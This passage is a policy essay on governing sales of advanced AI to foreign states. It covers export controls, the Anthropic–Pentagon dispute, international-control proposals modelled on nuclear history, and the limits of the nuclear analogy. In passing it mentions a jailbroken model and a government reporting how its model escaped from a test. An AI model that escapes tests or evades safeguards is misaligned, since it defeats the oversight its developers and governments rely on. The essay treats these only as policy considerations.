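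If an American company sold a model to a foreign government that used it to attack a neighbour, the neighbour would complain to the US government. American diplomats, and perhaps soldiers, would have to deal with the consequences. Voters can remove the politicians who allowed such a sale, but not the company's directors.

Altman accepts much of this. According to TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’*, he said while discussing Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon that it was "very important that the governments are more powerful" than AI companies, and that an elected process should make the most important national security decisions. If he means it, his objection to officials picking customers can't apply when the customers are foreign governments, because deciding which of them may have a powerful cyber tool is a national security decision.

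Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives the companies a better argument. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. A foreign government could ask for the same uses, and Washington might favour the sale for diplomatic reasons. If the state alone chose the customers, the company could not refuse.

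A company's freedom to refuse customers is therefore easier to defend than its freedom to sell. Anthropic used its freedom to refuse against Chinese-owned firms and the Pentagon. OpenAI's executives were considering sales to foreign governments in 2017, under the "countries plan", until the company's employees stopped it, according to The New Yorker. A law could require both the company and its government to agree before a foreign state gets a dangerous model. Allies could still be refused without explanation, as Britain's testers reportedly were with Mythos 5.1, but a plan like OpenAI's would be illegal without a licence.

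The Trump administration wants more than a veto over sales. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and is responsible for its relations with the laboratories. He said in an interview published on 19 October 2026 that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and said the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. The Information reported the threat in *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

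Michael said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Anthropic denies refusing to fix the problem, and the letter arrived more than four hours after the first call that its side described, so he must be counting from a later point. He also questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't get there first. But companies face the same dilemma as governments if each would hold back only when the others have to. Such a request then makes sense, because only a government can make a rule that binds all the American companies.

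Using export controls to make companies cooperate is different from using them to stop a dangerous sale. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when it describes the government's review system, because the system is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If Washington carried out that threat over, say, incident reports, foreign agencies would lose their models because of a dispute they had no part in. It would be hard to call that decision foreign policy, even though elected officials had made it.

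## The case for international control or shared ownership

Whether a country refuses to sell advanced AI, licenses its sale, supplies it to allies or lets companies choose their customers, someone in that country decides who may use a model and can later change that decision. People who favour international control or shared ownership want several governments to hold that power together, under rules that none can change alone.

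### The complaint at Évian

On 17 June 2026, five days after Howard Lutnick's letter cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies had lunch with Dario Amodei and other AI executives at Évian in France. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, thought it good that Washington saw the danger in such models, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American firms might lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported him saying more bluntly that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

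Europeans had worried for years about an American "kill switch" in fighter jets and banking systems. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, as saying the episode showed that "tech sovereignty was never abstract". The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need controls, but wanted Washington to exempt trusted partners.

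The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let some countries or companies use the restricted models. This would have addressed the Commission's concerns better than Macron's, because Washington could presumably still withdraw a partner's trusted status.

### National models and open weights

A government that fears being cut off can build its own model, download someone else's, or own one jointly with other governments. Macron promised at Évian to spend more on French AI. In December he told a Paris conference that any European frontier model would come from Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide a líderes europeos "más fondos públicos" a la IA* (2026). He also admitted that it was very hard to make progress without Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and he wanted long-term contracts with both.

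France would therefore still depend on foreigners, but it would have more time to react because the chips it had already bought would keep working. Replacing a foreign supplier also takes time. In June France announced it would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company it had used for about ten years, with a French competitor. The economy minister expected the change to continue into 2027, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*.

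American officials use the word sovereignty too. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, promised Asian and Pacific governments "AI sovereignty" through American export packages. Omaar (2025), in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, noted that this can seem paradoxical, since sovereignty usually means avoiding dependence on foreigners.

Downloading an open-weight model is cheaper than building one and protects a government from losing access to it, though the publisher can stop releasing new versions. Open weights also make international control harder, because an authority cannot ration models that anyone can copy. A government that relies on open-weight models has a reason to oppose common control of the most capable models.

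### What the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. The committee finished its report in March.

The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries could own enrichment plants as long as they promised peaceful use, inspectors would have to prove what the owners intended. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, and would own and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments and companies could still do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, under licence. Any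 enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its purpose. India's later argument that its nuclear explosion was "peaceful" would not have been a valid defence under this scheme.

The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so that its inspectors would know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. It would spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain no overwhelming lead, and other governments would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs. Part of the plan depended on "denaturing" fuel, or mixing it with material that made it useless for weapons. This works for uranium but not reliably for plutonium.

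### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but changed how countries would enforce its rules. He wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that seized a plant or built a bomb. Acheson and Lilienthal had relied mainly on the warning that a seizure would give other countries.

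The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could each veto action against themselves, and Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic cases so that they could not block their own punishment. The Soviet Union usually lost votes at the UN in 1946, so without a veto it could have faced sanctions or war by majority decision.

The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. Baruch's plan would proceed in stages, beginning with a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. The Americans would then have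 destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

The commission approved a version of Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto. The talks continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the plan's failure on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. That is true, but the plan also asked the Soviet Union to give up sovereignty some years before the Americans gave up their bombs, and even a Soviet leader much friendlier than Stalin might have refused.

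Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946, when Baruch presented the plan, the US administration had lost whatever hope it once had for international control. A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan.

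The study does offer some encouragement to people who want common control of AI. Proposals that sound naive in ordinary times can become official policy when leaders are frightened enough. Officials who cared mainly about national power supported international control for a while. The study suggests such support may be essential, but warns that it can be cynical and short-lived. Technical experts had real influence over the plans, although opponents called them politically naive.

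International control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons in several ways. Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s, but private companies lead in AI and will probably keep developing it whatever governments do. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than training runs. Once a country can strike back after a surprise attack, more bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which further advances in AI would add little. This last difference seems the most damaging to shared ownership, because every member would always have a reason to keep a better model for itself.

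### URENCO

Three friendly countries later managed a small version of what the Authority was meant to do. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, agreeing to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. At the time, Western power companies bought most of their enrichment from the United States, and the three governments wanted their own supply. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. By then the three countries' joint company, URENCO, and a French-led rival, Eurodif, were building plants.

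The British and Dutch governments each own a third of URENCO through state companies, and two German power companies own the rest. A committee of the British, Dutch and German governments, which must decide unanimously, supervises the company and controls security, nuclear safeguards and any transfer of the technology. The treaty forbids the partners to use the centrifuges to make nuclear weapons. This arrangement let West Germany, which had renounced such weapons, enrich uranium where its neighbours could watch.

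URENCO's customers buy enrichment but do not receive the centrifuges, much as a hosted customer uses a model without getting the weights. Even its plant in New Mexico runs European centrifuges on "black box" terms, similar to those reported for Saudi Arabia.

Requiring unanimity can slow decisions. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament objected to supplying fuel to Brazil without stricter controls on the resulting plutonium, and the partners quarrelled for years. But the Dutch concern was reasonable, since Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Germany could have ignored that concern if it had owned the whole company.

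### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972 that subcontracted for URENCO's Dutch partner. In 1974 his employer sent Khan, who spoke German and Dutch, to the plant at Almelo to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

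Pakistan used this knowledge to enrich uranium for its bomb and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on an early URENCO design. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

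Sharing increased the opportunities for spying, though a national project can have spies too, as the wartime American one did. Khan saw German designs in a Dutch plant because the partners had pooled their work and relied on each other's vetting of contractors. A joint AI laboratory would have the same weakness and less time to recover from a theft, because stolen weights would be usable almost at once, whereas Pakistan needed years to turn drawings into working machines.

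### Four designs for AI

| Design | What it would own | Who would vote | Who would get access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Inspectors and testing equipment, but no frontier model | Member governments, mostly through a smaller board | Nobody, directly; members that passed inspection might find suppliers more willing |
| Laboratory like CERN | Computers, models and research results | Member governments, with one vote each if it copied CERN | Researchers and agencies from member states |
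| Company like Intelsat | Models and data centres | Investors, in proportion to their shares | Members and paying customers |
| Chips for Peace | Nothing in common; companies keep their chips and models | Governments, through coordinated national rules | Countries that accept the safety rules |

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal for an AI agency like the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their use. At Évian, Altman asked for an "international forum" to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis. A forum would be much easier for governments to create and for companies to accept than an authority with those powers.

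The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, proposed a stricter version in 2025. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, and inspectors would monitor large collections of chips. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance, but neither can inspect laboratories. China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization the month before.

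None of these would have given Macron what he wanted. An inspection agency might have settled whether Fable 5 was dangerous, but it could not have supplied France with a model.

CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva, is one model for a jointly owned AI laboratory. It belongs to its member governments, which contribute according to national income and have one vote each. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European-led "CERN for AI", having earlier estimated the cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The European Commission also compares much smaller projects to CERN. One of them, the RAISE pilot, shares computing power and data among European scientists and began in November 2025 with €107 million.

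The name "CERN for AI" is a little misleading. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, but a laboratory that built a bug-finding model could not safely publish the model's weights. In practice, it would have to look more like URENCO, the jointly owned uranium enrichment company.

The most ambitious version is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. As with the Atomic Development Authority, the mere existence of a rival laboratory would be a violation.

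*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) suggests a commercial alternative. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium that owned communications satellites. Members invested in proportion to their expected use, and their votes matched their investment. The American member, the private company COMSAT, started with 61% of the votes, western Europe had 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared 8.5%. Important decisions needed COMSAT's votes plus another 12.5 points. COMSAT could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed some European votes, because the other three countries had only 8.5 points between them.

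An American president might accept such terms for AI more readily than a rule of one vote per country. The other members would get a share of the profits and some influence over a cut-off, but they could not prevent one if the United States could also act outside the company.

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposed *Chips for Peace*, whose name recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could enforce this by withholding them, which would give the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan influence even without a frontier model. But each member would keep its own export controls, so the United States could still cut off a partner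 before explaining why.

Nuclear governance has a more modest remedy for cut-offs. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A member that loses its fuel supply for reasons outside normal commerce can buy from the reserve if it meets the nuclear-safeguards conditions. An AI reserve might hold a recent model in a neutral country and serve governments whose supplier had cut them off. But models, unlike uranium, go out of date quickly, so the suppliers would have to keep supplying newer ones. Someone would also have to decide whether a cut-off was political or a response to a real danger, and Macron and Lutnick would have disagreed about that in June.

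### Washington and Beijing

Any authority with worldwide reach would need both the United States and China to take part. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. It is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

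Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should be used to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

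The dialogue does not bring shared ownership closer. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Washington had tightened its chip controls days before the summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. An incident channel requires much less of either side than the Baruch Plan did, since neither has to give up a model or admit an inspector, which is probably why they could agree to one. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

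### Slowness, capture and concentrated power

Critics expect any shared institution to be slow. CERN's council approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in December 1994, and the first beam went round it in September 2008. Governments would fall behind if they voted on every new version of a model, as Congress would if it issued each licence itself.

Supporters can answer that members need only vote on the rules and can let managers run the service. Intelsat put its first satellite in orbit within eight months of its founding agreement. But it moved that fast because COMSAT, the American member, had already ordered the satellite and managed the system for everyone else. Relying on one member in this way risks letting it capture the organization. The other members disliked American dominance and negotiated a new agreement, in force from 1973, that limited any one member to 40%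 of the votes on the board. That nine-year wait was tolerable for satellites, but it could be far too long if the strongest member of an AI consortium used the time to build a lead that the others could never close.

A company, like a state, could capture the institution. Most people able to inspect a frontier laboratory have worked in one or might want to, and an agency that paid much less than the laboratories would struggle to keep them.

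The objection about concentrated power applies most strongly to MAGIC. If one laboratory had the only advanced model, anyone who gained control of the laboratory would have no rival with a comparable model. Oppenheimer's group addressed this danger by proposing to spread nuclear plants among many countries. With AI, each additional site would hold a full copy of the weights, and Khan's career shows the risk of having more places to steal from. Members could instead keep fewer copies and divide the encryption keys, so that no government could run the model alone.

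Divided keys would make Macron's problem worse, however, because if every keyholder had to consent before the model ran, any one of them could switch it off. A better rule for recipients would keep the service running unless a fixed majority voted to stop it, and would let one government suspend it for a few days in an emergency. Under that rule, Lutnick could have acted on 12 June, but he would have needed allied votes to keep the models off until 30 June. The United States would have little reason to accept this rule without a large payment or something else it badly wanted, such as firm control over Dutch chipmaking machines. European governments could adopt the rule among themselves, but it would cover only the models they own.

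## How far selling AI resembles sharing atomic weapons

Supporters of all five positions draw on nuclear history. People who would refuse transfers cite the spying that followed wartime sharing with Britain, supporters of licensing copy the 123 agreement, and advocates of international control cite the Baruch Plan. Each precedent is relevant only if AI resembles nuclear technology in the way that mattered in that case. India's 1974 nuclear explosion, for example, is a warning about selling models if a customer can put a model to military use as easily as India did its plutonium.

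### Who makes the comparison

In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei called it crazy to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Trump administration was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 processors there in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," Amodei said, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He joked about bragging that Boeing had made the casings, which eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) also reported. The joke was aimed at people who think the United States benefits whenever foreign AI runs on American hardware. He thought the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so the sale would give away an advantage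 that China could not soon get for itself.

Amodei was criticising Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers who would have used the chips.

In April, Dwarkesh Patel repeated Amodei's remark to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on Patel's podcast. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang replied. Patel then made a milder comparison between chips and enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which the United States does not export freely. Huang called that a lousy analogy too, because "it's a chip that they can make themselves". He said Patel's logic would also justify restricting microprocessors or electricity. In the end, Patel claimed only that computing power "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind".

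Huang also told an audience at Stanford University that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors. He said he recommends them to his family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", as Tom's Hardware quoted him. Most of those people use the processors to play games. Officials worry about many thousands of far more powerful processors working together in one building, just as they worry about enrichment plants rather than the traces of uranium in a granite worktop. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang can sell more chips if governments restrict AI less.

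*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study how governments first reacted to the bomb. Others adapt theories of deterrence, propose an inspection agency, or borrow from the safety and liability rules for nuclear power stations. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, that private companies develop most AI, and that governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima.

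Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does little to justify arguing from precedent. The argument that inspectors should count chips because they count uranium holds only if chips resemble uranium in the ways that make counting work.

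### Eight properties compared

| Property | Atomic weapons | Advanced AI | Who gains if the likeness holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, from very few makers | Supporters of licensing and international control, who need something to count |
| Cost of copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Almost nothing for weights | Supporters of supplying allies, because one leak would do limited harm |
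| Taking it back | The owner can remove a bomb stored abroad | Possible for hosted access, impossible for weights | Supporters of licensing, who could enforce a right of return |
| Visible possession and use | Plants and tests leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible; copies and cyberattacks may not be | Supporters of international control |
| Separate civilian and military versions | Reactor fuel is far less enriched than weapons material | One model can serve both purposes | Supporters of licensing, who could draw a clear line |
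| Value for defence | Deterrence | Finding flaws in time to fix them, as well as deterrence | Supporters of refusal, because allies would lose little they could not get from a promise of protection |
| Speed of obsolescence | Decades | Months for models, years for chips | Supporters of refusal, because a mistaken transfer would matter for decades |
| Origin | Government programmes | Mostly private companies | Everyone except supporters of company choice |

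AI most resembles atomic weapons in its dependence on a scarce input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, since both are long, expensive processes that depend on an input few countries can produce. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single company controls some steps in making advanced chips, so on that measure chips should be easier to control.

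Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. The IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the amount from which it cannot rule out a weapon. No similar figure for chips would last, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the computing needed for a task halved every year, a country that stayed under a fixed limit could do eight times as much with its chips after three years. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may therefore delay others from getting a capability rather than prevent it.

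AI differs most from atomic weapons in how easily it can be copied. A country that steals a model's weights can put them in as many data centres as it likes, although it needs chips to run each copy. To build a second bomb after stealing one, it would need more plutonium or enriched uranium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes AI as similar to nuclear technology in its consequences but not in its physics, because models spread easily once the weights are out.

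Nuclear activity is also easier to detect than the use of AI. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within a week, and Truman announced the test before Stalin did. The Russian hackers who tampered with software updates from the American company SolarWinds in 2020 went unnoticed for about nine months. Investigators of a similar attack today might never learn whether the hackers had used an AI model. Chips are easier to detect than hacking but harder than nuclear activity. They give off no radiation for customs officers to detect, but a large data centre uses a lot of power and shows up on satellite images. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz cites, thought that if inspectors concentrated on hardware, verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the verification they had managed in nuclear arms control.

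Fuel for most power reactors is enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons material to about 90%, so a customer who wants to turn one into the other needs an enrichment plant. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ only in their model safeguards, so anyone who holds the weights could turn one into the other without a comparable facility. Alan Hickey, another researcher in Hatz's review, concluded from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that developers should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. That may be possible for a model trained only to read medical scans, but it is much harder for one that finds software flaws, because defenders and attackers ask it the same questions.

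Allies need advanced AI for their own defence more than they needed atomic weapons, and this is the difference that most weakens the case for refusing them. The United States could deny West Germany the bomb but promise to retaliate if the Soviet Union attacked, which gave the Germans much of the protection that a bomb of their own would have. It can't protect allies' software the same way. The threat of US military retaliation is unlikely to deter criminals who want to lock up a Dutch hospital's records, so the hospital needs to fix the flaw that would let them in.

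AI also goes out of date far sooner than atomic weapons. The United States still keeps B61 bombs in Europe, a type that entered service in 1968. A year-old model is a poor weapon against an organisation that has used a newer one to repair its systems, though it still works against others. A mistaken transfer of weights therefore does most of its harm early, and to people who are slow to install fixes. Chips stay useful for longer than models. Huang told Patel that developers had trained most models of the time on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and this weakens the claim that selling China an older chip is harmless.

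The last difference is that private companies developed advanced AI. This affects who knows enough to decide well more than who has the right to decide. Congress kept requiring licences from nuclear companies after it let them own their fuel, and it could also require licences from AI companies that have never taken public money. But in 1946 the scientists who understood the bomb had worked for the government, directly or through its contractors. Eighty years later, officials learned of a problem with Anthropic's Fable 5 from Amazon and had to ask Anthropic to explain the product.

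### Chips, weights and hosted access

How closely selling AI resembles sharing atomic weapons depends on what is transferred. Chips come closest to controlled nuclear material, though Sastry and colleagues note that an individual chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like the enrichment plant. A chip does the processing and isn't used up by it, so its owner can train one model after another.

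On that reading, Amodei's remark overstates the danger. H200 chips can't harm anyone until somebody trains or loads a model on them, and most Chinese buyers would probably use them for ordinary business. Selling them is more like selling good centrifuges to a country that already makes worse ones. The United States would have reason to refuse that sale too, but the decision would depend on how much better the American centrifuges were and how soon the buyer could match them.

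Delivered weights resemble a leaked bomb design, since the owner cannot recall either and a thief can copy both. But a design alone is not enough to build a bomb. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and within three years they had a credible plan. They had no plutonium, and the lack of it kept most countries from building a bomb. Sastry and colleagues point out that someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training, and that running the model takes far less computing than training it. Leaked weights are therefore worse than a leaked design, and the harshest nuclear rules, such as the McMahon Act's ban on sharing restricted data, suit weights better than they ever suited information about bombs.

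Hosted access is a service with few good parallels among weapons. The nearest civilian equivalent is uranium enrichment, which URENCO sells without handing over its centrifuges. But a reactor uses up its fuel, while an answer about a software flaw may be useful until somebody fixes the flaw.

There is a military precedent for an American company running a model in an ally's data centre. Since the 1950s the United States has stored nuclear bombs at allied air bases in Europe, under American guard, for allied aircraft to carry in a war. This lets the United States share the weapons without giving them away, but it depends on the host's goodwill. In July 2016, after a failed coup, the Turkish authorities cut the mains power to Incirlik, a base where the United States stores such bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans ran the base on generators for about a week. A company running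 a model in a foreign data centre could face similar interference from the host government, and would have no soldiers at the site.

### Locks for a rival's warheads

Members of Congress toured those European bases at the end of 1960. They found allied fighter-bombers on alert with American nuclear weapons fitted, and in some places a single American sentry with a rifle to stop an unauthorised take-off. American engineers were already working on a coded lock, later called a permissive action link (PAL), that sits inside the weapon and interrupts a circuit the warhead needs to arm. Early models took a short numerical code, and later ones disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American warheads assigned to NATO.

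The administration also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war just as an American one could. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the idea behind the American system at an arms control conference in Michigan without revealing its design. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is hard to say how much the Americans influenced that decision, because Soviet leaders had always worried about losing control of the army.

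The United States lost almost nothing by sharing the idea of coded locks on warheads. A Soviet engineer could not use it to build a better warhead or open an American one. Sharing the hardware would have revealed more, because an engineer could study a lock built into the arming circuit to learn how the weapon arms. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including some that failed. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's 2024 findings, the outcome depended mainly on the technology's complexity and on trust. Engineers from both sides had to work closely together on the more complex technologies, which risked exposing each side's secrets.

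Later decisions fit this pattern. In the 1990s the United States gave Russia armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, which revealed nothing about either side's designs. But the New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share PAL technology with China, and that American officials had later withheld it from Pakistan, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American PALs might contain a hidden kill switch, a concern that European ministers whose agencies use American AI would understand.

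Some AI safety methods are as cheap to share as McNaughton's idea. An American laboratory could advise a Chinese one to require two people to approve any copying of weights, or to keep logs that staff cannot alter. That would make it harder for a criminal or a rogue employee to steal a Chinese model, and it would not improve the model. (American spies might prefer the weights to stay badly guarded.)

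Other methods reveal capability or add to it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on a simulated network called Zero Energy. A rival laboratory that received a copy could find out how dangerous its own model was, and could train the model on the network until it broke in more reliably. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is useful to an army as well as a hospital. Even a warning can reveal capability, because a government that reports how its model escaped from a test also tells its rival that the model can escape. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September will raise this problem the first time either government has something serious to report.

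Safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. In one mathematical model in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can raise the total danger if it leads competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The history of PALs gives this some support. The locks made it easier for Congress to accept American warheads on allied bases, and by the end of the 1960s about 7,000 American warheads were in Europe. The locks probably still made the world safer, because most of those warheads would have gone to Europe anyway.

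Before sharing a method with a rival, officials could ask what it would newly enable the rival's engineers to do. If it would only help them keep unauthorised people away from a model, the case for sharing is strong. It would be better to keep a test like Zero Energy private and offer to run it on the rival's model and report the score. The rival would then have to let foreigners use its model, which takes more trust than Washington and Beijing have shown so far.

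### Which nuclear lessons carry over

Lessons from atomic weapons about how governments behave apply to AI better than lessons about nuclear materials do. An AI customer could stretch the word "defensive" as India stretched "peaceful" to describe its 1974 nuclear test. Spies got designs out of Los Alamos despite wartime security. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded from this that AI laboratories with equally tight security would still leak their main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. His conclusion is a problem for people who favor refusing to sell or share advanced AI, because their policy depends on secrets lasting.

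The history of nuclear treaties is also relevant to AI, as a caution to supporters of international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, again in Hatz's account, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries. They see no comparable understanding about AI between today's leading powers.

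Inspection would work for chips as it does for atomic technology, with limits that officials would have to revise every year or so, but not for model weights, because a country could hide them from inspectors. The right to demand goods back would not work for weights either.

The comparison with atomic weapons is most misleading about what an ally loses by going without. An ally without advanced AI loses a tool that can repair hospital software, whereas it was reasonable to assume that an ally without its own bombs lost little while an American guarantee protected it.

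The nuclear record is weaker evidence for controls than their supporters sometimes claim. Sastry and colleagues note that few countries have built the bomb and that no terrorist has used one. They think inspections and export rules likely deserve some of the credit, and they are probably right. But there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can compare it with one without inspectors to see how much was luck. The system also had decades to learn from its failures. The suppliers published their guidelines four years after India's nuclear explosion. At that pace, a bug-finding model sold on bad terms would be out of date long before a committee agreed on better ones.

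## Whether refusal delays a foreign state or sends it to another supplier

After the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain took six years to test its own atomic bomb. A government that cannot get an American AI model can find a substitute faster, by buying from another company or downloading an open-weight model that does nearly the same work. The first supplier may also relent before the government does either.

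### How much time a refusal can buy

A refusal delays a foreign government by at most the shorter of two times: how long the refusal lasts (R), and how long the government has to wait for a comparable substitute (S). In symbols:

delay ≤ min(R, S)

The June 2026 suspension lasted 18 days. If the nearest substitute was six months away, the suspension could delay a foreign user by 18 days at most. An indefinite refusal could delay the user by six months, but continuing it after the substitute became available would add no further delay.

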